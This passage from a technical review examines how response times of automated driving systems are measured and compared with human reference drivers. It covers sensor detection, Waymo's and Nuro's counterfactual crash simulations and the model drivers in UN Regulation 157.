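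The shortest response time estimates ranged from 1.6 seconds for a Hyundai Ioniq to about 2.6 for a BMW X5, with 1.7 for a Tesla Model 3. These times are long compared with Autoware's latency, but they describe ordinary driving with mild speed changes by the lead car. The researchers advise using emergency braking figures for safety studies. The estimates also varied with the gap setting, the road and the size of the lead car's speed change, so they aren't fixed properties of the cars.

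Part of the two seconds may come from deliberately smooth control. A cruise controller that responds partly to distance will lag behind the speed difference even with instant sensors, because the gap takes time to change. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) uses a model with separate settings for the time gap the system tries to keep and the delay in measuring the leader's distance and speed. An estimate of that delay would be closer to a response time than the shift between two curves, but it depends on whether the model matches the manufacturer's hidden software.

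### What each sensor measures

Drivers judge whether they are closing on the vehicle ahead mainly from its growing image and its brake lights. Radar measures closing speed directly from the frequency shift of the reflected signal. Most lidars measure distance and need at least two scans to calculate closing speed. A camera can detect brake lights, but it has to infer closing speed from changes in the image of the vehicle ahead.

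The size of the difference depends on the gap. The table shows this at gaps of 30 and 100 metres for the earlier worked example, in which both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the leader brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The detection limits for the three sensors are invented, but the limit for people is the one the annotators used.

| Evidence that the leader is slowing | Limit | Time to reach it, 30 m gap | Time to reach it, 100 m gap |
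|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: closing speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Lidar: shorter distance | 0.1 m | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Camera: wider image | 1% | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Person: looming | 0.005 rad/s | 0.5 s | 3.1 s |

At 100 metres, a radar could detect the lead vehicle's braking three seconds before a person could see the vehicle looming. Brake lights narrow this difference for people and cameras, but the annotation rules ignore brake lights when a driver already expects the lead vehicle to slow.

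An automated vehicle's response time depends on when we start the clock. Suppose a vehicle with radar brakes 0.8 seconds after the leader at the 30-metre gap, and we don't count the brake lights as evidence. Its response time is 0.7 seconds from the first radar evidence and 0.3 seconds from the first evidence visible to a person. If we time the human and the automated vehicle each from its own first evidence, the comparison leaves out the benefit of the better sensor. It is better to start both clocks when the leader begins to slow, because a sensor that detects braking sooner then produces a shorter response time.

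The sensors also differ in range and in how well they work in darkness and rain. Schoettle gives typical ranges of about 250 metres for radar, 200 for lidar and 150 for a single camera. He puts a person's realistic range at 1,000 metres by day but only 75 at night for an object lit by low-beam headlamps. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), an unlit stationary car at night comes into a person's view 2.5 seconds before impact and within lidar range 6.7 seconds before impact. In this conflict the machine's stimulus onset could be about four seconds earlier than the person's, regardless of how fast either driver processes what it detects.

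Schoettle rates radar as good in bad weather, lidar as fair and cameras as poor. Sensors have improved since 2017, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes radar as the sensor that works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo argues from its experience that cameras alone are not enough, and cites its overall safety record. That record covers the whole system, so it can't show how much sooner a vehicle brakes because of its radar.

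An early sensor reading is useful only if the software can interpret it. Schoettle rates radar as poor at identifying objects, and a stationary object ahead might be a stopped car or a roadside sign. To avoid braking needlessly, the software may have to wait for a camera or lidar to confirm that there is a car in the lane. In such a conflict, the radar's first reading is a poor starting point for measuring response time because it did not yet justify braking.

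All of these sensors have trouble detecting traffic beyond the leader. People can sometimes see through the windows of the car in front, and *openACC* notes that attentive drivers can anticipate slowing several vehicles ahead, while the cruise control systems could detect only one vehicle ahead, or in a few cases two. In a line of five cars that each respond 1.8 seconds after the car in front, the last car responds 7.2 seconds after the first. In the recordings, lines of cars using cruise control amplified small changes in speed from car to car, while human drivers absorbed them. Radio messages between vehicles don't need a line of sight, so they could tell a car about traffic further ahead, but only if the vehicles ahead carry the equipment.

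### Matching the start and end points

The SHRP2 response times include brake lag, so they are not comparable with times that end at an ADS's logged brake command. To compare the two, analysts have to measure deceleration in both vehicles and apply the same threshold.

Even when the end points match, a difference of 0.2 seconds in one conflict may be a marking error. The annotators of the SHRP2 events could disagree by almost 0.3 seconds about the stimulus onset without having to discuss it. Averaging many events reduces random error. If the typical random error were 0.15 seconds, the error in an average of 36 events would be about 0.025 seconds. But averaging would not reduce the error if the annotators tended to mark the onset too early.

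*ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviews 13 open datasets of automated vehicle recordings. Twelve contain ten samples a second and one contains a single sample a second. Data with ten samples a second can have an actual resolution coarser than 0.1 seconds. In the *openACC* road tests, the satellite receivers delivered only three to five positions a second, and the researchers interpolated the rest.

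Speed errors also make it harder to find the start of braking. One receiver listed by Zhou and colleagues has a speed accuracy of 0.14 metres per second. If errors in successive samples were independent, the acceleration calculated from two samples 0.1 seconds apart would have an error of about 2 metres per second squared, as large as moderate braking. With samples half a second apart, the error falls to about 0.4, but the analyst can no longer place the start of braking precisely.

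A more serious problem arises when the vehicle's own perception determines when the leader braked. Suppose the leader brakes at 0 seconds, the software detects it at 0.8 and the vehicle sends a brake command at 1.0. The vehicle's log puts the leader's braking at 0.8, which gives a response time of 0.2 seconds instead of 1.0. The later the software detects the braking, the more of the true delay the log leaves out. If the software never detects the leader, the event has no response time and drops out of the average, just as human drivers who never responded dropped out of the SHRP2 sample.

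Analysts can avoid this by measuring the leader independently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes track tests at the University of Michigan that used precise satellite positioning on a Tesla and on the robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. The researchers needed no data from the Tesla's software and sent it none. On public roads, nobody can fit equipment to every leader, but developers can reprocess the sensor data after the drive, using later data to help interpret earlier moments. This can recover braking that the vehicle noticed late, but not braking that its sensors never recorded.

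### Braking before the leader

If an automated vehicle detects a red light or a queue beyond the lead vehicle, it may, like a human driver, brake before the lead vehicle does, which gives a negative response time. It may also have no separate response to the lead vehicle.

Negative response times can distort an average. Suppose a system's response times in four conflicts are −0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. The average is 0.3 seconds, but it rises to 0.57 if the analyst drops the negative value as meaningless. The system then looks slower because its earliest response is left out. Keeping the value can bias the comparison with human drivers, because the SHRP2 triggers rarely flagged drivers who braked early and gently, so the human average contains few early responses. Reporting the number of early responses separately is clearer.

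Tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues show how timing a response can produce odd results in these situations. They ran Autoware three times through each of 36 simulated situations in which another car cut in from the next lane. They measured the time from when that car began to move sideways to when Autoware began to brake. This time was zero in 98 of the 108 runs and at most 0.1 seconds in the other ten.

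A reaction time of zero does not measure how fast Autoware reacts. The researchers gave it the exact positions of the other vehicles, which removed any detection delay, but planning alone took 0.12 seconds on average on the full-size vehicle described earlier. The simulated car may already have been braking for a vehicle that was very close, since the gap was under 2 metres in most runs, or the simulation may not have reproduced the computing delay. The assessment labels every time below 0.7 seconds as fast, so it gives these zeros the same label as a quick response to a surprise.

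The labels also don't measure how well the car handled the conflict. When another car drifted partly into its lane, Autoware braked within 0.2 seconds in all 108 runs. In 55 of them, the gap still shrank to less than a fifth of its initial size or the two cars overlapped lengthwise, although they never collided. Liu, Wang and colleagues use the reaction time only to help explain a result and leave it out of the score.

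### The check of Waymo's open data

Only two of the 13 datasets that Zhou and colleagues reviewed record an ADS, and both come from Waymo. The larger one, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contains more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with the positions of the Waymo vehicle and the traffic around it. It seems to be a good source of response times for a real driverless system.

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, tested the dataset against recordings that did not depend on the vehicle's own sensors. In January 2023, a helicopter followed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix and Chandler and filmed them from 500 feet (about 150 metres) at 30 frames a second. The researchers extracted each vehicle's path from the video and checked it against distances measured by hand. The errors in distance travelled were typically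 about a metre, and the researchers corrected for them when comparing how vehicles followed other vehicles and changed lanes.

Zhang and colleagues compared the helicopter recordings with the Waymo data in three situations, which were pulling away at traffic lights, slowing to a stop behind another vehicle, and changing lanes. In all three, the helicopter recordings included behaviour outside the range in the Waymo data. Five of the 38 stops in the helicopter data followed a pattern that was very unlikely given the 775 stops in the Waymo data. At traffic lights, robotaxis in Phoenix typically crossed the line about two seconds behind the car ahead, a shorter interval than any in the Waymo data, although this rests on only seven cases. They conclude that the Waymo dataset underrepresents short gaps and sharp braking.

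The reason for the difference is unclear. The Waymo clips all date from before 2021 and come from several cities, whereas the helicopter data come from one area in 2023, after updates to the driving software. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test for stops treats 29,450 comparisons between pairs of stops as separate observations, although they all involve the same 38 stops from Phoenix. The reported p-value of less than 0.0001 is therefore too low.

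For response times, the more important limitation is that the comparison deliberately removes any constant delay. To compare two stops, the researchers stretched or compressed them in time until they matched as closely as possible. If every response in the Waymo data were half a second too late, this test would not detect it. The study gives good reason to doubt that the dataset accurately shows how hard these vehicles brake, but it doesn't measure the error in the response times.

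Waymo's data processing is a more direct reason for caution. Its software smooths each path after the drive, using both earlier and later frames, so sudden braking can appear more gradual and begin too soon. Suppose the software averages acceleration over a one-second window centred on each moment, and an analyst marks braking when deceleration reaches 1 metre per second squared. A leader that suddenly brakes at 5 metres per second squared appears to brake 0.3 seconds too early, while a follower that brakes at 3 metres per second squared appears to brake only 0.17 seconds too early. The measured response time is then 0.13 seconds too long, even though the software smoothed both paths in the same way.

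The dataset is still useful for studying how traffic moves around an automated vehicle. However, response times calculated from it are for software from before 2021, and nobody outside Waymo can measure the errors introduced by smoothing the data. A developer with the original logs could calculate the times much more accurately, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's method.

### Scoring the gap instead of the time

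Liu, Wang and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't require choosing a stimulus onset, the moment when the leader's braking became visible or surprising. In their car-following test, the leader pulls away, holds a steady speed and then brakes to a stop. They record the distance between the two cars when the automated vehicle begins to brake. Early braking produces a larger distance instead of a negative response time.

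The researchers classify the gap as aggressive below 2 metres, assertive from 2 to 5, normal from 5 to 10, conservative from 10 to 15 and ultra-conservative above 15. Autoware completed 120 runs without a collision, with the lead vehicle braking at between 0.3 and 7 metres per second squared. The gap when the lead vehicle began to brake ranged from 17.3 to 59.6 metres, with a median of 41.1, so every run counted as ultra-conservative.

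This result mostly reflects how far back Autoware was driving. While the leader held a steady speed, the median time gap was 8.5 seconds, whereas the assessment counts 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal. The median gaps in time and distance suggest a speed of about 5 metres per second. At that speed, responding 1.5 seconds later would have reduced the median gap to about 34 metres, still more than twice the limit for the most cautious category. The measure can't distinguish a quick system from a slow one at such distances.

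The danger of a given gap also depends on speed. The deceleration needed to stop behind a stationary vehicle is the speed squared divided by twice the gap. At 8.3 metres per second, the top speed of the car in this test, a gap of 5 metres requires 6.9 metres per second squared. That is almost the 7.06 that Liu, Wang and colleagues treat as the physical limit on a dry road, yet they class the gap as normal. At 30 metres per second, a crash would be unavoidable even with a gap of 15 metres. The researchers describe their boundaries as engineering choices, and faster roads would need new ones.

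The required deceleration would be a better score than the gap alone, because it accounts for speed and doesn't require a stimulus onset. It would be harder to apply to the SHRP2 drivers, because it depends on the distance to the lead vehicle, which researchers can only estimate from those recordings.

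## Simulating the system and a human reference in the same conflict

Researchers put an automated system and a human reference in the same conflict by replaying a recorded emergency on a computer with a different driver in the following vehicle. They call this counterfactual simulation because it estimates what would have happened if someone or something else had been driving.

### How a replay works

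A replay of a rear-end conflict has five steps:

1. Researchers reconstruct the conflict by working out where each vehicle was at every moment. They use video and sensor recordings or, after a crash, police reports, photographs and the data the cars stored.
2. They delete the original driver's braking or steering, so that the following vehicle carries on as it was.
3. They put the automated system's software, or a reference driver, in control of the following vehicle.
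4. They run the conflict again. The lead vehicle brakes as it did in the recording, and the new driver responds.
5. They score the result by whether the vehicles touch and, if they do, how fast and with what risk of injury.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a standstill at 8 metres per second squared. The leader stops after 25 metres, so the follower has 45 metres in which to stop. The response-time formula gives a response time of 1.07 seconds for NIEON, Waymo's attentive reference driver, which travels 21.4 metres in that time. In Waymo's simulations, NIEON's deceleration then rises by 30 metres per second squared each second until it reaches 8.3. Stopping that way from 20 metres per second takes 26.8 metres, so NIEON needs 48.2 metres in total and hits the stationary leader at about 27 km/h. A system that responds in 0.5 seconds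 and brakes in the same way stops 8 metres behind the leader.

If the gap is 30 metres instead, NIEON also stops in time, with 1.4 metres to spare. So the number of crashes a system prevents compared with NIEON depends on which conflicts the researchers choose to replay.

### What a replay assumes

In a simple replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the new driver does. This matters little for the lead vehicle, whose driver is looking ahead and seldom brakes differently because of the car behind. It is a much bigger problem for a third vehicle behind the follower, which may drive straight through the follower in the simulation if the automated system brakes half a second sooner than the original driver did.

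*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem in simulations of what Waymo's cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. The simulations checked whether the car's new path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users, including the vehicle behind. Waymo acknowledged that the results may be unrealistic if those road users would have reacted to the new path. Counting every overlap as a crash blames the system for crashes that a real driver would have avoided, but ignoring the vehicle behind misses rear-end crashes caused by the system's hard braking.

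A model of how people respond can supply the reactions missing from a replay of recorded traffic. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fractional Collisions* from Nuro, the self-driving company where they work. Nuro's simulated system turned right into traffic and then stopped for no good reason. The recorded vehicle that had right of way could not react, so the replay flagged a conflict. When the researchers gave that vehicle a range of human responses, it avoided the collision 91.5% of the time.

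A replay also assumes that simulated sensing matches real sensing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* notes that some earlier methods ignored perception altogether or applied a single correction factor for it. Ignoring perception would shorten the response time of the Autoware vehicle described earlier by an average of 0.28 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in that time, which could easily turn a simulated crash into a near miss.

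Waymo simulates its sensors, including their range, field of view and measurement noise. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon and three colleagues at Waymo also gave every software module a delay that it exceeds only 5% of the time. The modules would rarely all be that slow at once, so this choice biases the results against Waymo's system. But the simulations did not cover faults in individual modules or the rarest, longest delays. If a system overlooks one stopped car in a thousand, a handful of replays with working sensors will almost certainly not reveal that failure.

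A simulation study also has to set who drives before the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues let Waymo's system drive the whole approach in its usual way, then shifted the vehicles' timing so that they still met. NIEON took over from Waymo's system at the same speed and position. This isolates the emergency response, but the human reference also benefits from the system's cautious driving. In car following, if the system kept a long gap, NIEON would start with the same gap, and both might stop easily.

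The reconstructions are uncertain too. Scanlon and colleagues used a single version of each crash, although the quality of the records varied. Most reconstructions also left out uninvolved traffic, so a swerve into the next lane may look safer than it was.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

The main published comparison between Waymo's system and NIEON is a study that Scanlon and colleagues issued in 2022 and SAE published as a conference paper in April 2026. They started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers did not simulate the system in the role of a heavy vehicle or motorcycle, or on roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 mph.

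This left 72 crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes a separate simulation for each vehicle the company's system could replace. The system replaced the initiator, the driver whose surprising action started the conflict, in 52 simulations and the responder in the other 39. It avoided a crash in all 52 initiator simulations without urgent braking or steering, which the study defines as deceleration above 0.5 g or a sharp turn.

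| Result when Waymo's system was the responder | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit it from behind | 3 |
| It avoided a collision without an urgent manoeuvre | 20 |
| It avoided a collision with an urgent manoeuvre | 12 |
| It made an urgent manoeuvre but still collided | 4 |

The comparison with NIEON covers only the last two rows. Of these 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.

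None of the 16 was a rear-end conflict in which the system drove the following vehicle. Nine happened at intersections, and the other seven were head-on or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In the three rear-end crashes among the responder cases, another vehicle struck the system's car, and Scanlon and colleagues left them out because no response could have prevented them.

The study's role assignments also exclude rear-end crashes from the comparison. When a driver runs into a vehicle ahead that is behaving normally, the trailing driver counts as the initiator. Waymo's system never needed an urgent manoeuvre in that role, so there was no emergency response to compare with NIEON's. For the other conflict types, Waymo fitted separate response-time models to additional naturalistic data. The study therefore supports the general method but provides no direct evidence about response times behind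 a braking vehicle.

Waymo's system and NIEON both avoided all seven collisions outside intersections. Of the nine at intersections, the system avoided five and NIEON three. A difference of two in 16 is too small to establish that the system prevents more collisions. If the two were equally good and chance decided each of the two conflicts that separate them, the system would come out ahead in both one time in four. If we treat the 16 as a random sample of such conflicts, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of collisions avoided run from about 48% to 93% for the system and from 35% to 85% for NIEON.

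The injury results are stronger. For each simulated collision, the researchers calculated the chance of a serious injury from the impact, then added these chances across the 16 conflicts. Compared with the original crashes, the total fell by 93% with Waymo's system and by 84% with NIEON. This left 7% of the original risk with Waymo's system, less than half of the 16% left with NIEON.

All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and the system had the lower injury risk in every one. Chance alone would produce this result once in 64 times. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the lower risk mainly to the system's earlier responses. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer when the vehicles collided. This is reasonable evidence that the system responds sooner than NIEON to left-turning vehicles, at least in Waymo's simulator.

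The 84% needs careful interpretation because the baseline consists of fatal crashes, in which nearly any other driver would have done better than the one in the record. Some of those drivers were impaired, and the study suggests that many made little or no attempt to avoid the crash. NIEON also drove at the speed Waymo's system had chosen. In one case, the system drove at the speed limit while the original driver had been travelling slightly below it. NIEON did not respond in time and, because of the higher speed, hit the turning vehicle a little faster than the person had.

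### Counting fractions of a collision

With a range of response times instead of NIEON's single one, a conflict can also be scored as a fraction of a collision. In the earlier example with a 20-metre gap, a driver has to respond within about 0.9 seconds to stop in time. If 30% of attentive drivers respond that quickly, scoring the conflict as 0.7 of a collision is more informative than scoring it as a full collision.

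Roy-Singh and colleagues score conflicts with a program that first classifies each one as one of 32 types and identifies the initiator and the responder. Simple rules, checked by people, mark when the responder could first have noticed the danger. The program then replays the conflict with many combinations of response time, braking strength and how quickly the braking builds up. Each replay ends either without a collision or with a collision at one of three severity levels. For collisions between two vehicles, the level depends on how much the impact changes their speeds. The researchers weight each result by the probability of its combination to get the expected number of collisions, which they call fractional collisions.

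They tested the method on 82 SHRP2 events and on dashboard-camera recordings from the company Nexar. As a control, they simulated each conflict with a responder who never brakes.

| Events | Number | Actual collisions | Predicted collisions | Collisions if the responder never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, ended in a collision | 17 | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
| SHRP2, ended without one | 65 | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
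| SHRP2, all | 82 | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar, all | 168 | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The study's headline result is that the model's SHRP2 total is within 1% of the real number of collisions. The total is this close because two errors nearly cancel: the model predicts 4.4 collisions too few in the first group and almost 4.6 too many in the second. Some of this error is expected, since a different driver might have avoided a crash that happened or crashed where the real driver escaped.

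But the two errors balance only for a particular mix of events. The sample has about four near-collisions for every collision, while the SHRP2 pool it came from had 497 near-collisions and 33 collisions, or about 15 to one. If the 82 events are typical of the pool, the same model would predict about 59 collisions there, nearly twice the real number. Roy-Singh and colleagues say they chose the 82 to represent the expected range of drivers, so the 1% figure depends on how well they did that. On the Nexar recordings, the model predicted 40% too few collisions, which they attribute to the large share of crashes in that set.

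The test data are also not entirely new, because the model's response times for rear-end conflicts come from earlier work on SHRP2. The model predicted severity less accurately than the total number of collisions. It predicted about two collisions in the most severe class, but none occurred.

The researchers then put Nuro's system in the responder's place in 205 of the events. It collided in 26 of them, compared with 103 collisions for the original drivers and 68.42 for the modelled ones. Half of the events were crashes to begin with, so a new set of human responses was bound to collide less often, and the drop from 103 to 68 has nothing to do with automation. The fair comparison is therefore 26 against 68, a reduction of 62%, rather than the fourfold reduction that the study also reports.

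That gap is far too wide to be due to chance, unlike the two events in 16. The human model is the weak point, because an error in its assumed response times would affect all 205 events in the same direction. The totals also combine many types of conflict, so they do not give a separate figure for rear-end conflicts.

Replays of a quarter of a million miles of Nuro's own test drives included 376 conflicts that another road user had started, and the modelled human drivers did better than the system in 13 of them. In one, a car cut into the system's lane at 35 mph and the simulated system collided lightly with it, while 56% of the modelled drivers avoided any contact. The cut-in was partly an artefact of the simulation, because the simulated system was no longer where the test vehicle had been, so the other car moved over right beside it. Nuro still treats such cases as things to improve, which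 may be the best use of the method.

### How ReD simulates a driver

ReD, Waymo's newer reference driver, calculates the whole response, so no one has to mark times by hand. Schumann and colleagues built it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking or steering, and keep a safe distance. Its strongest preference is to avoid a crash, or at least make it less severe.

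At every time step, the model starts with what the simulated driver can see, which is the size of the other vehicle's image and its looming. The driver can't detect looming below a threshold, so they don't notice slight braking far ahead. They estimate distance and speed from the image, and these estimates are less precise when the vehicle is further away.

The model then samples many paths the other vehicle might take, giving more weight to those that respect traffic norms, such as staying in lane. Without this weighting, the simulated driver would expect any car in the next lane to swerve into its path and would brake all the time. When a vehicle breaks a norm, the model relaxes this weighting, so the driver treats further violations as more likely.

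Next, the model compares the driver's current plan with these predictions. The worse the expected outcome, the larger the surprise, which the model adds to a running total, as in the accumulators described earlier. While the total stays below a threshold, the driver extends the old plan by one step. Once the total reaches the threshold, the driver drops the plan and searches for a new one. The search covers a limited number of options because people under time pressure cannot consider them all. The model also adds 0.2 seconds for moving the foot between pedals.

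This cycle produces the 1.4-second response time that Schumann and colleagues report for a 1.5-second gap at 15 metres per second.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The lead vehicle starts to brake |
| 1.4 s | The simulated driver perceives the braking, and surprise starts to build up quickly |
| 2.0 s | The total reaches the threshold, and the driver chooses emergency braking |
| 2.2 s | The following vehicle starts to slow |

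The simulated driver could have swerved, but at this speed the model treats leaving the lane as worse than slowing down. In a second example, at 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, the driver perceived the braking after 0.2 seconds and chose a new plan 0.4 seconds later. It braked and steered around the lead vehicle, changing its plan twice more during the manoeuvre.

An analyst can use this to find out why a reference driver was slow, which the response-time formula cannot show. If an automated system responds 0.6 seconds before ReD, and ReD spent 0.6 seconds waiting for visible looming, the system's advantage probably comes from its sensors. However, the visual input as described does not include brake lights. A person surprised by brake lights could start to respond before the looming becomes visible, so some of that advantage may exist only because the model leaves them out.

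### What ReD was tested against

For rear-end conflicts, Schumann and colleagues ran 28 combinations of speed and gap 32 times each, for 896 runs. They compared the results with the regression line from the pooled experiments described earlier, and with a second one that relates how hard drivers brake to how urgent the situation is when they start braking. The model followed both trends.

Comparing ReD with a regression line is a weaker test than replaying recorded events and comparing ReD with the driver who was there, because the line gives the average response time of other people in other conflicts. ReD could match that average and still be wrong about a particular conflict or about how much drivers differ. At a 1.5-second gap, the pooled line for people who were only driving gives 0.97 seconds, while ReD took 1.4 seconds in the traced run. One run can't establish ReD's average, but an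 analyst judging a single crash would see only one run, so a comparison with ReD should use many runs.

ReD mostly brakes at low speeds and tends to swerve at high ones, as researchers generally expect people to do. Schumann and colleagues found no rear-end studies detailed enough to test this pattern, and they present it as a prediction.

The researchers had better data for two other types of conflict, because they could recreate simulator experiments almost exactly. In one, at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane. When the car headed straight at them, most participants crashed, and ReD crashed in 82.3% of its runs. ReD matched the typical response times but not how they changed with the angle of the oncoming car. In the other experiment, in Canada, a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. The researchers had adjusted the model's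 parameters by hand to fit the rear-end and oncoming-car results, so only the Canadian experiment tested the model on data not used to set them.

The simulated driver's adjustable settings can affect whether a system meets a standard based on it. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the oncoming-car conflict fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. A system that crashed in 60% of those conflicts would do better than the first version but worse than the second.

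Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent human driver", but the research aimed to reproduce what people in experiments did, including their crashes, which is closer to a typical attentive participant. Waymo also says that ReD can model how a driver avoids getting into a conflict, but in the rear-end tests the researchers set the speed and the gap before the leader braked. They also chose which traffic norms applied in each type of conflict. They say a general version is feasible but did not build one, so running ReD on thousands of varied conflicts without human help would require more than the published tests cover.

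### The developer as author of the standard

All four researchers behind the 16-conflict study worked at Waymo, as did four of ReD's seven authors. Engström helped write the response-time formula, the NIEON study and the ReD paper. A company that builds both the system and the human model makes many small decisions, and a slightly slower human model makes the system look better. The company could make the model too slow without bad faith, by checking unexpected results more closely than expected ones.

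Not all of the published choices favour Waymo. NIEON never looks away, it was given the system's cautious approach, and the simulated software ran with long delays. These are good reasons to doubt that Waymo rigged the comparison, but they help less in judging how large the true difference is, because nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison.

The ReD paper passed peer review at *Nature Communications*, which took eleven months to accept it, and Waymo has released the research code. According to Waymo, the licence covers research, teaching, personal experimentation and scientific publication, including academic benchmarking, but not commercial use. A university group could therefore supply the missing rear-end test by running ReD on SHRP2 near-crashes and comparing it with what each driver did, as Olleja and colleagues did with the regulatory models. But the licence covers only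 the human reference, so outsiders would still need Waymo's software and simulator to check the automated system's side of the comparison.

Nuro's study does not solve this problem, because Nuro also tested its own system against its own human model. There is independent research on crash rates. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. The institute called Waymo's results encouraging. Its researchers excluded about a quarter of the reported automated-vehicle crashes because they were duplicates, off-road events or not real crashes. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage, and a crash rate cannot show whether NIEON or ReD responds as people do.

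Waymo has also used a human model to defend its system in public, after the Santa Monica collision described earlier. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) notes that the 14 mph figure came from the company's earlier model, not from ReD. If both drivers braked equally hard, the 8 mph difference means the car responded only about a quarter of a second sooner. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that such models start only when the child appears. A rough calculation supports his objection, since a driver approaching at 10 mph, with the modelled human's slower response and the same braking, would have stopped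 before reaching her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) puts the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one, so 17 mph was legal. Whether it was careful enough is part of a federal investigation that was still open in June 2026.

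## Reference drivers in vehicle regulation

Waymo and Nuro each chose the human driver they compared their own system with. A regulator that wants to hold every manufacturer to one standard has to choose the reference driver itself, and UN Regulation 157 is the clearest attempt to do so. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway and may ask the driver to take over. It describes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs.

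### Preventable and unpreventable conflicts

An annex to the regulation, which UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe) publishes, divides conflicts into preventable and unpreventable ones. A tester simulates a conflict with a model driver in the following vehicle. If the model driver avoids the collision, the conflict is preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the conflict counts as unpreventable, although the annex allows that an automated system may be able to prevent some of these crashes. The annex covers three scenarios:

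- **Cut-in:** a vehicle from the next lane suddenly merges in front.
- **Cut-out:** the lead vehicle suddenly leaves the lane and exposes a slower or stationary vehicle ahead of it.
- **Deceleration:** the lead vehicle suddenly brakes.

The annex offers the models as guidance, and a tester may use either. The regulation's main text also contains binding requirements that don't depend on a model, and some are stricter than the model drivers.

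### The first model and its fixed delay

The first model driver can only brake, and always brakes in the same way. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing, a total of 1.15 seconds. Its deceleration then rises steadily over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

The start of the 1.15 seconds depends on the scenario. In a cut-in or cut-out, they start when the other vehicle's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since drivers normally wander up to that far. In a cut-in, the model driver brakes only if the time to collision is also under two seconds. Behind a braking leader, the 1.15 seconds start when the leader's deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared.

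That last threshold is high. In the earlier worked example, the leader brakes at exactly 5 metres per second squared. Under a literal reading of the rule, the model driver's response time never starts, and the model driver runs into a leader that is braking quite hard. The drafters can hardly have intended this, but anyone who applies the model to gentler braking has to add their own rule.

According to the annex, the model driver can avoid hitting a leader that brakes at up to 1.0 g if the time gap is two seconds. The annex illustrates its models with simulations at speeds up to 60 km/h, the range in which the regulation sets its own minimum gaps. If the leader reaches 1.0 g of braking instantly, the model driver stops about 5 metres behind it from 60 km/h and about half a metre behind it from 130 km/h.

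The regulation allows shorter gaps than two seconds. At 60 km/h, an automated car must keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the leader. If the leader then brakes at 1.0 g:

distance available = 26.7 + 14.2 = 40.8 metres

distance the model driver needs = 19.2 + 23.2 = 42.3 metres

The leader stops in 14.2 metres, and the model driver travels 19.2 metres during its 1.15-second response time. The model driver hits the stationary leader at about 17 km/h, so the conflict is unpreventable by this standard. Yet the regulation's main text requires the system to avoid hitting a leader that brakes at full force, unless that leader has just cut in and shortened the gap. A system that brakes like the model driver would have to respond within about 1.06 seconds to comply.

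The binding rule for cut-ins includes something close to a response time. The system must avoid the collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel was 0.3 metres inside the lane, and if the time to collision at that point is more than:

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the time to collision needed to match the other vehicle's speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for responding and building up the braking. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the system has to avoid every such collision with a time to collision above 1.18 seconds.

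### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates risk and brakes in proportion to it. It uses fuzzy logic to rate how unsafe a situation is on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the first model uses only a threshold.

The model driver compares the gap with two distances. In the formulas below, u is the follower's speed, v is the leader's speed and 0.75 seconds is the reaction time:

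safe distance = 0.75u + u² ÷ (2 × 4) − v² ÷ (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u² ÷ (2 × 6) − v² ÷ (2 × 7)

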